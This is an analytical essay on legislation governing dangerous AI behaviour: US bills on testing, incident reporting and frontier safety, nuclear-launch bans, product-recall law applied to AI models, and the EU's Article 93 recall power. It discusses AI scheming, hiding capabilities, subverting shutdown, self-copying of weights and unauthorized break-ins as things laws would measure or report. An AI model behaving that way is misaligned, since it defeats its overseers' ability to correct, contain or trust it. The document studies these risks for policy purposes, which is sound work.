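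S. 2938 mentions self-replication once, in its requirements for a plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI. The energy secretary would have to send Congress the plan within 360 days of enactment, and it would have to summarize what the tests found about several behaviors and abilities, including "self-replication capabilities" and scheming. The bill defines scheming as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The bill also counts scheming itself as an adverse incident.

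Break-ins do not appear by name, but an unprompted one would probably be a "loss-of-control scenario", a term that includes a system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The term also includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, it applies to a chatbot that writes 200 words when the user asked for 100. This definition is too broad for a ban, which would take nearly every product off the market, but it does less harm in a testing program, where the result is only a number in a report.

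Suppose the tests find that a model copies itself to outside servers in every trial. The program would give the developer a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the model, but the developer could still release it the next morning, having taken part and handed over what the department requested. A developer that released a harmless model after refusing to hand over its weights would owe at least $1 million a day, because the bill requires developers to take part in testing but does not require their models to pass. A developer might not even have to wait for its results before release, because the bill does not say when participation is complete, though the department could try to interpret "participate" as including the wait.

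The bill contains no approval step, although Biometric Update, a trade news site, referred to "pre-market approvals". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) describes the bill more accurately, noting that the Energy Department would get no power to regulate developers. But it argues that a duty to supply information, backed by fines, is "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into active regulation. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) found the bill ominous because the program would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

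The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed the bill as in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it had been since its introduction.

### Sherman's research program

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed an even milder bill. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a summary by his office, says the bill addresses the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than AI as a tool in human hands. The bill would authorize research grants and set up a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication, self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation, and to prevent them.

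The summary mentions no duties for companies, so developers could apparently ignore any methods the program produced. The list also mixes self-replication, which leaves traces on servers, with self-awareness, which has no agreed test.

Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The bill is more modest because, according to the summary, the six-month pause in AI research that Elon Musk and others called for in 2023 never happened and no future pause is likely. The summary suggests spending "a few million" dollars on the problem instead.

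In June 2026 Sherman tried to add similar language to a large House bill, apparently that year's National Defense Authorization Act, through two amendments that would not ban any AI behavior. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research to control AI systems' ability to develop self-replication and the other traits. The companion amendment would widen one of the bill's definitions to include AI processes that show signs of "ambition", such as hacking.

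### Moran's incident reports

On June 25, 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that comes closer to naming Russell's two acts. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to report certain events to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that they had happened. These include behavior suggesting that a model is trying, on its own, to copy its weights out without authorization, and a model's attempt to gain unauthorized access to tools, systems or privileges. Developers would also have to report dangerous capabilities and near misses in which only luck prevented an incident.

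The bill handles some drafting problems better than a simple ban would. It covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. It also leaves out behavior that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the result suggests that the model would do the same in real use. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to whether a model is capable of the reportable behavior. A small model that is good at breaking into servers could therefore be covered, which is not possible under S. 2938.

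Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office argues in a press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Moran called the bill an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. A developer could owe up to $2 million a day for failing to report, but would owe nothing under the bill for the break-in itself.

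Russell had told senators that reporting has to come before any involuntary recall. Moran's bill would make such a recall difficult. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local agency could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, so another law might allow a shutdown based on a report. The bill does not authorize the Commerce Department to withdraw a model.

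This protection has a good reason behind it, since people report more when they can't lose their license for it. Similarly, in aviation, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to use the reports to punish them. But a break-in by an AI model is usually not an isolated mistake, and the developer that reports it may still be selling the model.

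LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Later that summer, Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The Obernolte–Trahan proposal

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal in June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced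 AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among its sponsors. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. The companies would choose their own risk thresholds.

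The largest companies would also need a licensed outside organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate. If the organization recommended corrections, the company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them. The section on these assessments does not itself require the company to make the corrections, although later regulations might.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A bright-line ban does not allow this weighing. In principle, a model that sometimes copied itself without permission could meet the bill's standard if it was useful enough.

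All developers of covered models would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft. Such incidents include unauthorized removal of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The bill does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report an agent that broke into one outside server and then stopped.

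The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft's table of contents lists no such power. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model too, and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. But the secretary could not issue one merely because a model had copied itself. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unauthorized copy might be good evidence of that risk, but the government would have to argue in each case that it was.

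According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has remained there. Other bills from that summer take the same approach to related subjects. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal center track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This is close to the successor problem that a ban on self-replication faces, but the bill only requires the government to monitor it. In the Senate, the *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), aims to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

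### Testing before banning

In 2023 there were good reasons to measure dangerous behavior before banning it. Researchers had few tests for self-replication, and a hasty ban could easily have covered ordinary server work. The stated purpose of S. 2938 is to give Congress test data on which to base regulation. By observing many agents on copying tasks, drafters could learn how often agents exceed their authorization and which definition would separate those cases from routine scaling. An agency can also revise a test faster than Congress can amend a statute. Obernolte made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

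The argument that measurement is too immature is weaker now, because by 2026 Palisade and Anthropic had both measured how well models copy themselves when told to. It is still hard to know how often models would do so unprompted. Incident reports from real use, like those Moran's bill provides for, would probably reveal more about that than further laboratory tests.

This argument also depends on agencies having more room to adapt than the bills give them. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary can propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the Commerce Department could not respond when more efficient training puts capable models below the threshold.

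The other difficulty is that a test with no required passing score doesn't take any model off the market. Under S. 2938, a developer whose model does badly loses only the time and effort of taking part, so it has little of the incentive that Russell expected a recall to create. The developer might still hold the model back for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, but the tests are classified, so customers might never learn the result. Moran's reports would also be exempt from public disclosure. The FRONTIER Act is better on disclosure, because it would require the largest companies to publish redacted assessments.

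Supporters of S. 2938 can answer that testing is only the first stage. The energy secretary's plan would have to recommend standards and licensing requirements based on the test results, and these could define what counts as failing. But Congress has not yet passed S. 2938, and the plan would bind nobody until Congress passed a second law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. If they lapse on January 3, 2027, their sponsors could try again in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers after the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

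## The ban on nuclear launch by autonomous AI

Members of Congress have been more willing to write an outright ban when the danger is nuclear war. In April 2023, four of them announced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, three months before Russell suggested a similar rule in a footnote to his testimony. The bill lapsed without a vote, but in June 2026 a Senate committee added a similar ban to the annual defense bill.

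### What the 2023 bill would have forbidden

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act came from Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Three more senators, none of them Republican, signed on. The House bill had 25 cosponsors, five of them Republicans, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

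The bill would bar the government from spending federal funds, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. Its full text is in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals.

Under the bill, meaningful human control requires people to control the selection and engagement of targets as well as the time, location and manner of use. An officer who approves a list of targets but lets software choose the moment to fire would not meet this standard.

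The bill defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The wording comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rules on autonomy in weapons, and may leave a gap. A device that fired missiles at preset targets whenever sensors detected a nuclear explosion on American soil would launch them without anyone choosing the time. But because the device would not select its targets, the Pentagon could argue that it was not an autonomous weapons system and that the ban did not apply.

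The ban also covers only money spent to *use* such a system. Read literally, it would let the Pentagon design, buy and install one. The section's heading refers to deploying nuclear weapons, which suggests that the sponsors intended a broader ban.

Markey's office presented the bill as a way to write existing policy into law. The policy comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's statement of what nuclear weapons are for and who controls them. In it, the department promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

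The bill would have codified only part of that promise. The 2022 policy would require a person in the loop for an AI early-warning system, because the system informs the president's decision. The bill would not, because the system neither launches anything nor picks a target. If the system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond might launch because of it.

The bill did not pass in 2023, although some websites report that it did. Congress Docket's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) shows that the House version went to two committees on April 26, 2023, the day it was introduced, and lists no later entries. The Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, according to LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), and stayed there until the 118th Congress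 ended.

### Redundancy and vagueness

The Pentagon already forbids what the bill would have banned and has shown no wish to do it, which is an obvious objection to the bill. The sponsors say in a press release, republished by the local news site Framingham Source, that the bill protects against "any future change in policy". A posture review sets out one administration's views, and the next can replace it without asking Congress.

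The bill's own findings illustrate how easily such documents change. They quote the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, but the department had issued a new version in January 2023, three months before the bill was introduced. The bill would have used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapons system as it stood on the day the bill became law, so later revisions to the directive would not have affected it.

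A statute might also carry more weight abroad, because a foreign government has more reason to believe a law than a policy paper. The bill cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created in 2018. The commission wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. On balance, the redundancy objection shows that the bill would have changed little at first, but it could still have protected against a later change in policy.

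The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because the definition of meaningful human control lists what a person must control but does not explain what counts as controlling it. A president who approves a machine's chosen targets and timing after two minutes' thought has formally controlled both. The bill does not require that the person understand the recommendation, see the evidence behind it or have time to reject it, though the word "meaningful" seems to imply all three.

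The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A 2026 attempt to define it sorts weapons by the risk they pose to human life if they fail, with little or no risk at Level 1 and moderate to high risk at Level 2. These levels do not specify how much judgment an operator must exercise.

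### The policy Congress enacted in 2024

In December 2024 Congress put a milder version of the idea into law in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of the safeguards it lists is the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This means a person must act before a launch can go ahead, so a system that fires unless somebody objects would violate the principle.

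This goes further than the 2023 bill in one respect, because it also covers the validation of communications from command authorities. An AI system that validated a forged launch order would undermine that safeguard.

Section 1638 does not prohibit anything. Its statement of policy uses the verb "should", the section sets no penalty, and its official title begins with "Sense of Congress". It also encourages the military to consider AI for early-warning networks, the use most likely to shape a president's decision.

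Supporters described the provision in stronger terms than its text uses. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop it, claims that the provision ensures human control over final authorization. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says the provision directs that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the section, and "must" appears only in a line of the sense of Congress that urges care in adopting AI tools.

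### The 2026 bills

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, or S. 4113. It would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", and it drops the spending mechanism and the phrase "meaningful human control". The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

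Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed on June 2 with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Her press release, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026), announces "an absolute prohibition" on using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. But the bill also lists these uses among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official may approve after testing. A court would presumably enforce the ban, but removing these uses from the list would resolve the contradiction.

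Six days later, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. They are the senior Democrats on the Senate's defense spending panel and its Armed Services Committee, respectively. Under the bill, the defense secretary "may not use" AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute provides otherwise. The words "or autonomy" would cover the tripwire that the 2023 bill might have missed.

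The Coons–Reed text is the one that advanced, when the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, according to the Arms Control Association, which traces the nuclear clause back to the 2023 bill. The committee's version covers detonation as well as launch. Slotkin had expected the bill to include her own proposal. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, she said that inclusion in the base text means both parties agree. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported the clause alongside limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

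| Measure | Legal form | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act (2023) | Ban on spending | Launching, or selecting or engaging targets, without meaningful human control | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 defense act | Statement of policy | AI that compromises nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out a launch decision | Law since December 2024 |
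| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Direct prohibition | Executing a launch or detonation | Sent to a Senate committee in March 2026 |
| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Direct prohibition | Selecting targets or executing a launch | Sent to a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill | Direct prohibition | Deciding to initiate a launch or detonation | Out of committee in June 2026, not yet law |

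Small differences in wording would greatly affect which launches each bill bans. If an AI system decided to launch and two officers turned the keys, the Senate defense bill would apply, but Slotkin's might not, because people executed the launch. Her office's summary, the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that the *decision* should stay with the commander in chief, but her bill does not quite protect that. If the president ordered a launch and software sequenced the missiles, Slotkin's ban would apply and the defense bill's would not, even though this arrangement is much less frightening.

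The Senate defense bill also lacks a ban on using AI for targeting, which Gillibrand's bill includes. A president under pressure chooses from options that others have prepared, so an AI system that prepares them influences the decision. None of the bills clearly prevents an AI adviser from recommending a launch that the president then orders. A lawyer could argue that the Pentagon has used such an adviser "for the decision", but the ordinary reading is that the president decided.

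The Senate defense bill, S. 4784, reached the full chamber on June 15. According to BillTrack50, its managers withdrew a motion to begin debate on July 23. By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On October 22 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging lawmakers to include limits on military AI in the fiscal 2027 act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Negotiators for the two chambers could still drop or soften the nuclear clause.

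### What each kind of rule would stop

In a hypothetical case, the Pentagon wants to build a system that would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed the president and everyone in the line of succession.

Section 1638 would give the plan's opponents a good argument. A senator could cite it at a hearing, and the department's lawyers would have to explain why the system did not compromise the principle of positive human action. But the secretary could still go ahead without anyone breaking a law that a court could enforce.

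A spending ban deters the officials who sign contracts and pay bills. Spending money for a purpose that Congress has prohibited can violate the Antideficiency Act, which allows dismissal and, for knowing and willful violations, up to two years in prison, so cautious officials refuse to sign. The ban also rests on Congress's power over spending, one of its least disputed powers, which helps if a president claims that lawmakers cannot tell the commander in chief how to run a war. But the 2023 bill's wording may cover only money for using the system to launch. In that case, the violation would not take place until the day of the nuclear war, when the threat of prosecution will not deter anyone.

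A direct prohibition applies to the conduct itself, whoever pays for it. Its main advantage is that an order to hand the launch decision to a machine would be unlawful under the Senate defense bill, and American officers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. Under section 1638, the same order would only go against policy. Neither Slotkin's bill nor the Coons–Reed text gives the prohibition its own penalty. Private citizens would struggle to sue because they would have to show that a secret program had injured them personally. Enforcement would depend on military lawyers, inspectors general and the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon.

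One expert quoted in the June 2026 article *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. That criticism is fair for most of the Senate text, which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and would let autonomous weapons kill if people exercise appropriate judgment. It is less fair for the nuclear clause, which has no such qualification.

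### How it differs from a ban on self-replication

The nuclear clause is a bright-line prohibition on what people may delegate to a machine. It is not a behavioral ban in Russell's sense, such as a ban on self-replication, which would restrict what a machine does when nobody has asked. People worried about losing control of AI most fear an accident in which an AI agent breaks into a nuclear command network and launches a missile on its own. Neither the Senate defense bill nor the 2023 bill would cover that launch, because the defense secretary would not have "used" AI for the decision and no official would have spent money on it.

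The nuclear ban concerns delegating the launch decision to a machine, so it avoids the question of authorization that makes self-replication hard to define. Under the Senate clause, no one can authorize a machine to decide on a nuclear launch without a new statute, so investigators would not need to establish what permission the system had. They would look for a human decision, and large military programs produce many records of such decisions.

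The two bans also differ in whom they bind. The nuclear clause governs one department, which already has lawyers, inspectors and a chain of command to carry it out, while a ban on self-replication would have to govern every developer of a capable model and perhaps everyone who downloads one. Slotkin argued in a statement from her office that "the first place to start should be at the Pentagon". Congress controls the Pentagon's budget and can summon its leaders, so it has much more influence there than over someone running a downloaded model.

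No company sells a product whose purpose is to decide on nuclear launches, so the ban would take nothing off the market and require no one to redesign a model. Russell wanted his red lines to be hard to meet, but the Pentagon can comply with the nuclear ban by carrying on as before, so the ban creates no incentive for safety research.

The 2026 military bills show the contrast most clearly because they deal with both kinds of danger. Gillibrand's bill bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, but if a contractor's model tries on its own to copy its weights elsewhere, the contractor only has to report it. S. 4784 takes the same approach. Section 1634 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) requires large AI contractors to report "unauthorized autonomous action" and other worrying behavior by their models, but not to withdraw the models. They must report within 72 hours if the behavior poses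 an acute risk to national security. The duty applies to companies that have at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

On break-ins, the Coons–Reed bill takes the opposite approach to Russell. It exempts autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" from its review of new weapons if the Defense Department reasonably judges them non-lethal. The military has its own uses for software that can break into computers. Unlike a ban on nuclear launch by AI, a general ban on AI break-ins would therefore need an exception for the government or require the Pentagon to give up a weapon it wants.

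## How a forced recall of an AI model would work

The military bills would only require contractors to report a model that acts on its own, whereas Russell wanted such a model taken off the market immediately. American law already makes companies recall cars, toys, pacemakers and food, and these recalls follow roughly the same steps. Someone detects a defect, and the company or a regulator declares it serious enough for a recall. An order or an agreement then sets out what the company must do, users learn of the recall, and the company repairs or removes the product. It may later sell a corrected version.

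### How recalls work for other products

| | Cars | Consumer products | Medical devices | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must tell the regulator | Within five working days of finding a safety defect | Within 24 hours of learning of a possible serious hazard | Within ten working days of starting a repair or removal to reduce a health risk | Within 24 hours of finding that food is likely to cause serious harm |
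| Who can order a recall | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA, but not for meat and poultry |
| What the regulator must find | An unreasonable safety risk, or a breach of a safety standard | A substantial risk of injury | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | A reasonable probability of contamination or an undeclared allergen, and of serious harm or death |
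| When the company can object | Before the final decision | At a formal hearing before the order | After an order to stop distribution, but before a recall order | Within two days of an order to stop distribution |
| Usual remedy | Free repair | Refund, replacement or repair | Repair, new instructions or removal | Removal and destruction |

Companies start most recalls themselves, and the government's power to order one matters mainly as a threat. Congress gave the FDA this power over most food in 2011. The agency first issued such an order in 2018, when a company selling kratom, a herbal product, refused to recall goods contaminated with salmonella. The Agriculture Department, which oversees meat and poultry, cannot order recalls, but it can withdraw its inspectors. Plants cannot legally operate without them, so companies usually cooperate.

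Recall notices work best when the seller knows who has the product. Carmakers use registration records to write to every owner, normally within 60 days of telling NHTSA about the defect. Toy makers rarely know their buyers, so they depend on press releases and retailers, and many recalled toys stay in people's homes.

Recalled products can go back on sale under fairly mild conditions. A dealer can deliver a recalled new car once a mechanic has fixed it, and a toy maker can sell a redesigned toy. A device maker may need FDA clearance for the changed device. A food recall usually covers only certain batches, so the company can keep selling the rest. None of these laws requires a company to prove that the fault will *never* recur, which was Russell's condition for AI.

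Medical device law also protects people who depend on the product. An FDA recall order cannot cover devices that individual patients have, or devices in hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous than keeping them.

### Tesla's recall by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, after Teslas using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency concluded that Autosteer, the feature that keeps the car in its lane, did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a recall. It sent the cars a free over-the-air software update that made warnings more prominent and checks on the driver stricter. Owners kept driving their cars, and Autopilot stayed available throughout.

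This was legally a recall, because the law lets a carmaker repair a defect instead of buying the car back, and a software update counts as a repair. The FDA's rules similarly count the correction of a medical device as a recall, even if the device stays in the hospital.

A patch can reach two million cars within days, but someone still has to check that it fixes the problem. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation to find out whether the update had worked. Cars with the new software had also crashed, and drivers could undo part of the fix.

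If Congress applied the car recall rules to AI, a developer could comply by adding a filter overnight while the model stayed online. That would put much less pressure on the developer than the withdrawal Russell wanted. A recall statute for AI would therefore have to specify whether the model goes offline during the repair.

### An AI model in the same process

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can detect a defect more easily than a carmaker can, because it can keep logs of what the model does. It can also hide a defect more easily, because outsiders see the effects of a break-in but usually cannot tell which model was responsible without the developer's records. A recall law would need a reporting duty like the one in Moran's bill, without the clause that stops agencies from using the reports against the developer.

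Car law allows five working days, which would be too long for an AI agent that can copy itself within an hour. The medical device procedure fits better, since the FDA can first stop distribution, then hear the company's objections, and then order a recall. An AI agency could suspend a model within hours on limited evidence and lift the order a few days later if the evidence turned out to be weak.

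The order also has to identify the product. A car recall lists models and production dates, but the term "AI model" usually refers to a combination of weights, instructions and safeguards, any of which the developer can change quickly. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic models at the center of the June 2026 dispute described below, share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use. A fault in those safeguards would justify recalling only Fable 5. If the fault was in the shared weights, the order would have to cover both models, along with any versions that customers had adapted and any copies that cloud companies were serving.

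The developer could notify account holders at once by email, but many people use a model through another company's app and may not know its name. The remedy could be retraining the model, adding a filter, removing a tool such as internet access, or going back to an older model. Someone other than the developer should test the repair before the model returns to use, preferably on both the behavior that caused the recall and close variants of it.

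A recall cannot remove every copy of a model once its weights have been published, so an effective intervention has to come before release. After release, the developer can stop offering the file, and a government can order websites to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it. Those measures would probably end most commercial use, but downloaded copies would remain in use, and a patched version replaces the old one only if the user installs it. Car owners generally want their brakes fixed, but a criminal who downloaded a model to break into computers has no reason to install a patch that prevents this. Russell conceded part of this problem in 2023, urging Congress to act quickly because the spread of open-source models would make enforcement "increasingly difficult."

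Recalling a hosted model, by contrast, cuts off everyone immediately, so a business that has built its product on the model loses service at the same moment as the people the government is worried about. An AI recall law could borrow from the device rules and let hospitals or power companies keep a model while they switch to another, if that were safer than cutting them off.

### How many violations should trigger a recall

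Suppose a chatbot handles a billion sessions a day and breaks a rule once in every 100 million sessions, or ten times a day on average. If the violations are independent, the chance of a day without one is about 1 in 22,000. Under a law that required withdrawal after one violation, this chatbot would stay in service for about 2.4 hours on average.

A rival with the same failure rate but a million sessions a day would last about 100 days before being recalled. Counting violations therefore penalizes a model for being widely used, even when it is no more likely to misbehave in any one session.

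The larger chatbot would have to fail no more than once in 365 billion sessions to average only one violation a year. Testing could hardly establish this. Under the statistical "rule of three", if *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 365 billion would take about 1.1 trillion sessions without a violation, or three years of the chatbot's entire traffic.

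The violations are also hard to find. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless session in a million would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it also caught all ten real violations, about 99% of its alerts would be false. A regulator that acted on unconfirmed alerts would recall models for violations that had not occurred.

Existing recall law mostly avoids the problem because it considers how often and how badly a product fails. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if a part fails a "significant number" of times in normal use. That number need not be large, and courts also consider how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. Under some food rules, a single violation is enough. Since 1994 the Agriculture Department has treated raw ground beef as adulterated if it contains any detectable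 amount of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. But the company loses a batch of beef and can keep making more, whereas an AI model has no batches because every user gets the same weights.

Russell's response to providers that could not meet his criteria was "If that's not possible, so be it." One objection is that every widely used model would be withdrawn, including the safest one available, and some users would turn to downloaded models that nobody monitors. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) similarly argues that perfect resistance to "jailbreaks", or techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, is probably impossible today, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument holds for any behavior that a developer can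 make rare but not impossible, because a widely used model is still likely to produce it at some point.

The objection is convincing for defamation, where each chatbot answer carries a small risk. It is weaker for self-replication and breaking into computers, the two acts Russell cared about most. A developer can largely prevent self-replication without predicting everything the model might try, by keeping the weights where the model cannot reach them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Break-ins are harder to prevent without removing the internet access that makes agents useful. Still, a product that broke into 3,650 computers a year would be intolerable, however many sessions it handled.

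A sensible law would therefore set different triggers for different acts. One confirmed case of a model copying itself, unprompted, onto an outsider's machine could justify suspending the model until the developer found the cause. For defamation, the trigger could be the rate of defamatory statements, or a failure to correct a known falsehood. The law would also have to allow for sudden changes in the failure rate, because violations are not really independent. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can use it the same afternoon, and last month's rate no longer predicts the current one well.

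### Federal orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies destroy AI models, using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading customers about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

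In those cases the companies' offense was how they had obtained or kept the data. The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a recall for bad behavior. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly matched thousands of customers. The settlement banned the company from using such technology for security in its stores for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms derived from them.

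Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, three years before the settlement, so the order came too late to protect the customers the system had wrongly flagged. To call a practice unfair, the FTC also has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. With an outright ban, the agency would not have to weigh injury against benefits. The FTC could perhaps use the same power against a chatbot whose maker had misled customers about its safety, but deleting a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users would be a much larger step than anything in these cases.

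### The European Union's recall power

The European Union has a power written specifically for general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission could not enforce this until August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

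Unlike Russell's automatic rule, Article 93 lists no forbidden acts, and the Commission may use it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter with the model still on sale. The article sets no conditions for a recalled model's return to the market. The AI Act defines recall, which includes disabling use, for AI *systems* but not for *models*, so it is unclear what a provider would have to do about weights that people had already downloaded.

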